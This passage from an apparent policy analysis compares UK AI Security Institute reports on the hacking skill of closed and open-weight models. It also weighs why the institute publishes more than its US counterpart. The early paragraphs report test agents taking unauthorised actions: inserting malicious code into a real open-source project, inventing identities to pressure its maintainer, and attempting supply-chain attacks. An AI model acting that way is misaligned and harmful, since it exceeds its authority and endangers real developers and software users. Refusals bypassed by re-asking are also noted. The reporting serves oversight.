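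In that post, the institute also estimates how fast models are improving. Experts estimated how long each hacking task would take a person, and timed people on more than a third of the tasks. The institute then worked out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the faster trend by so much that the test could no longer measure them properly. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every try.

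Two later reports cover the models' conduct rather than their skill. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute ran 122 attempts with seven models on two simulated networks, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In ten of the attempts, agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, Dunton (2026) reported on 6 August in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

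The public learned of this within nine days of the last attempt. The disclosure embarrassed the institute as well, because it had given the agents open internet access with some safety filters off, as the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* acknowledges. But the disclosure is only moderate evidence that the institute is willing to publish, because the agents had targeted real people and the institute would have had trouble keeping the matter quiet.

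The institute had more choice about whether to publish its report of 28 September. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people will install, more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Nobody outside would have known of this result if the institute had not published it.

On 1 December, the AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a better-protected simulated network, built with no deliberate way in. Both models in the title broke through it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute switched off the models' hacking safeguards and warned that the results don't describe the versions on public sale.

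None of these reports is known to have come out before the developer announced the model. UK AISI has used its early access to have findings ready soon after a launch, but the public hasn't seen them in time to influence the launch.

### How far the open-weight models trail

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. The testers give every model the same tasks, match each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar scores, and count the months between the two release dates. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks, with five attempts each, as well as the simulated networks.

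On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 from five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, from nearly seven months earlier. These comparisons produced the headline estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

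DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones, one of UK AISI's simulated networks, than the headline suggests. It did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the best models on that test. That is closer to CAISI's result, which put V4-Pro about eight months behind across five fields. UK AISI gave the simulated networks less weight because it had only a few of them, and because a model may stall on one through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

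The institute also reported that a full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of the Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Refusals by the open-weight models barely affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but complied after the testers asked again a few times. The testers made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true gap between them and the closed models may be slightly smaller.

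The AI Security Institute warned in July that its estimate couldn't predict whether open-weight models would match the leap made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An open-weight model did so before the end of the year. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, reports that Moonshot's model did about as well as Anthropic's on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest one.

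Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, a gap of four months, or five counting to November, when Moonshot published the weights. Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than April's Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If Kimi K3.1 Pro only matches Mythos Preview, the gap is six or seven months. UK AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held, while the models anyone can download had become better at hacking.

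### Comparing the two sets of reports

Measured by the parts of candour, the British reports on closed American models are about as good as those on open-weight Chinese ones:

| Part of candour | Closed American models | Open-weight Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Names the model | Yes, except in the joint report on Kimi K3 | Yes |
| Gives numbers | Success rates, average steps, number of attempts | The same, and costs |
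| Describes methods | Token limits and set-up, but many tasks are private | The same |
| Includes unfavourable findings | Unauthorised attacks, a broken safeguard | Refusals that were easy to get round |
| Delay after release | Days for Mythos Preview | About a month for GLM-5.2, about three for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| Publisher | The institute | The institute |

Early access let UK AISI finish testing Mythos Preview before its launch, but the institute could start testing GLM-5.2 only when everyone else did. These delays are the reverse of those in the invented case of Heron and Juniper.

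The main difference is that anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it on public hacking tasks to see whether the British scores look plausible, but hardly anyone can do this for Mythos Preview because Anthropic never put it on general sale.

Both sets of reports are also selective in ways that outsiders cannot measure. The institute tested open-weight models for much of 2025 but published no estimate of the gap until July 2026. It did not need developers' permission for those tests, so confidentiality probably does not explain the delay. Government testers may leave some work unpublished only because nobody has written it up.

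### Does this refute the structural explanation?

The closest comparison between the two institutes is from April and May 2026, before the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. In those months, UK AISI published named reports on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI published a full report on neither, though it had agreements with both developers and used GPT-5.5 as a comparison model in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Access was voluntary in both countries, so voluntary access can't be enough to stop a tester from publishing. The difference must have another cause, such as the wording of the agreements, CAISI's instructions or its own preferences.

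The best remaining argument for the structural explanation is that the agreements may be worded differently, with British officials having negotiated a right to publish that their American colleagues lack. Neither government has released its agreements, so outsiders cannot rule this out.

Fear of losing access doesn't seem to have stopped UK AISI from publishing an unflattering result on GPT-6 Astra either. It published the result about two weeks before the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped its request to keep new models from British testers. A tester that adjusted its reports to protect its access would have had good reason to wait. UK AISI may still have softened the text, and readers would have no way to tell.

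The developers may have agreed to these reports because the reports suited them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said the model was so dangerous that the company had to launch a programme costing over $100 million to secure important software. According to Epoch AI, sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. A government laboratory gave the company useful support by finding that the model was the first to complete a simulated network attack. High scores can also attract customers, since a model that is good at finding security flaws is valuable to the people who repair them.

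That account explains the reports as a group less well. Axios reported that Anthropic had estimated a rival would need six to eighteen months to release a model with similar hacking skill. UK AISI showed 23 days after the announcement that OpenAI already had one. In the December comparison, a freely downloadable Chinese model matched one of Anthropic's. Neither company gains much from reports that its agents attack software projects without permission. If the developers have a veto, they haven't used it to block everything they dislike.

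The structural explanation can be defended more convincingly by arguing that findings about capabilities are less sensitive than findings about safeguards. The capability reports of April, May and December give detailed success rates, whereas outsiders learned little about how GPT-5.5's safeguards failed. The 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the rate at which the model's safeguards failed, but no 2026 title or summary in the institute's publication list gives such a rate for a named American model. In February 2026 the institute published an automated method for breaking the best-defended systems, but presented it as a research technique, not an assessment of a product.

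The 2026 list includes work on open-weight protein models and on whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools, but it also has no headline result on how much a named closed model would help somebody make a biological weapon. Publishing such a result could be dangerous whoever developed the model, so its absence is only weak evidence of deference to companies.

UK AISI has sometimes left out the names of the models it tested. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that the institute's first published results, in May 2024, called five models red, purple, green, blue and yellow. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* describes these models as publicly available, so the testers can't have needed the colours to protect an unreleased product. They were still trying to get early access from most of the large companies that spring, and may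 plausibly have left out the names to be polite to developers whose next models they wanted. They may equally have wanted readers to look at their methods instead of ranking the models.

The other clear case is the joint report on Kimi K3, which doesn't name the American models, as Shen (2026) also noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. UK AISI named American models in its own posts before and after the report, so any request for anonymity more likely came from CAISI or the developers.

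Politics may partly explain the British institute's openness. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the institute's published findings as "visible proof" of the country's commitment to responsible AI development. If ministers want such proof, the benefit *b* in the earlier formula is higher, and the institute has more reason to publish even if its agreements are no better than CAISI's.

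Google, the one leading developer with strong British ties, has had less public scrutiny from the institute. As of late October 2026, the institute's list has no title or summary about a test of a named Google model, though it has several about Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The reason might be favouritism, a stricter agreement or simply that Google's models weren't the best at hacking. In its December report on the two OpenAI models, the institute wrote that it expected to test leading models from other companies in future.
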